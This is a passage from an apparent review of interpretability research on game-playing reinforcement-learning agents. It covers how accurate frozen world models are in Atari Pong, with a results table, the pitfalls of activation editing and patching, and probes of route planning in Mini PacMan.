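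Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents of this kind and then froze their world models. When a separately trained player took control inside them, balls disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, and one model lost the player's paddle. The researchers also trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in real Pong. (The agent called STORM is unrelated to the video model of the same name.)

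| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents win easily, so good play doesn't prove that an agent can predict where the ball will go. An agent that predicts poorly can still play well, because during a real game it receives real frames, which correct the errors that build up when a world model runs on its own predictions. It can respond to the ball it sees now without being able to simulate the ball's path for long. If it relies on the opponent's paddle, it may not even need to represent the ball accurately.

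Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model only has to be accurate near the situations the current policy produces, because new experience keeps correcting it during training. They tested this by freezing the world models earlier while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not, so the explanation is at best partial. Each original agent also comes from a single training run.

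The ball's small size may be part of the problem, since errors in so few pixels add little to a model's training loss. Lu and colleagues retrained the world models with an extra penalty for errors in the ball's pixels. Policies trained on the pictures from these models improved by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs, but the best still averaged only −1.0. Anand and colleagues' encoders had low probe scores for small objects, which fits this explanation.

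### When an edit misleads

An edit can put a network into a state that no screen would produce. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trying different strengths on one maze, and Bush and colleagues had to multiply their vectors by four to steer their nine-layer network. If a large edit changes the action, the network is sensitive to that edit, but it may not use the information in the same way during normal play. Patching is safer because the copied activations come from a real screen, though combining parts of two runs can still create a state the network has never been in. Copying from a screen where the object being studied is in the same place, as in the maze study, measures how much of the effect comes from combining the runs.

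The opposite error occurs when a network carries the same information along two pathways. Erasing the information from one pathway then changes nothing, like blurring only the ball in the example with two equal signals. Later layers may also compensate for a change in earlier ones, which Wulff and Cangelosi mention as a possible reason why patching some late layers had an effect in the unexpected direction. A researcher who finds no effect should edit all the known pathways together before concluding that the network ignores an object.

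The clearest results come from games with simple boards and networks whose activations keep the board's layout, so the activations for a given box are easy to find. The last hidden layer of the standard Atari network has no such layout, and no study appears to have edited the positions of two moving enemies separately.

The closest attempt is a preliminary experiment by Bush and colleagues with Mini PacMan, a small maze game in which one or more ghosts chase the player. Probes could partly read which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps. The planned route often led towards a pill or an edible ghost, and the agent changed large parts of it during the game. The probes read only the agent's own route and the experiment included no edits, so it doesn't show whether the agent stores each ghost's position.
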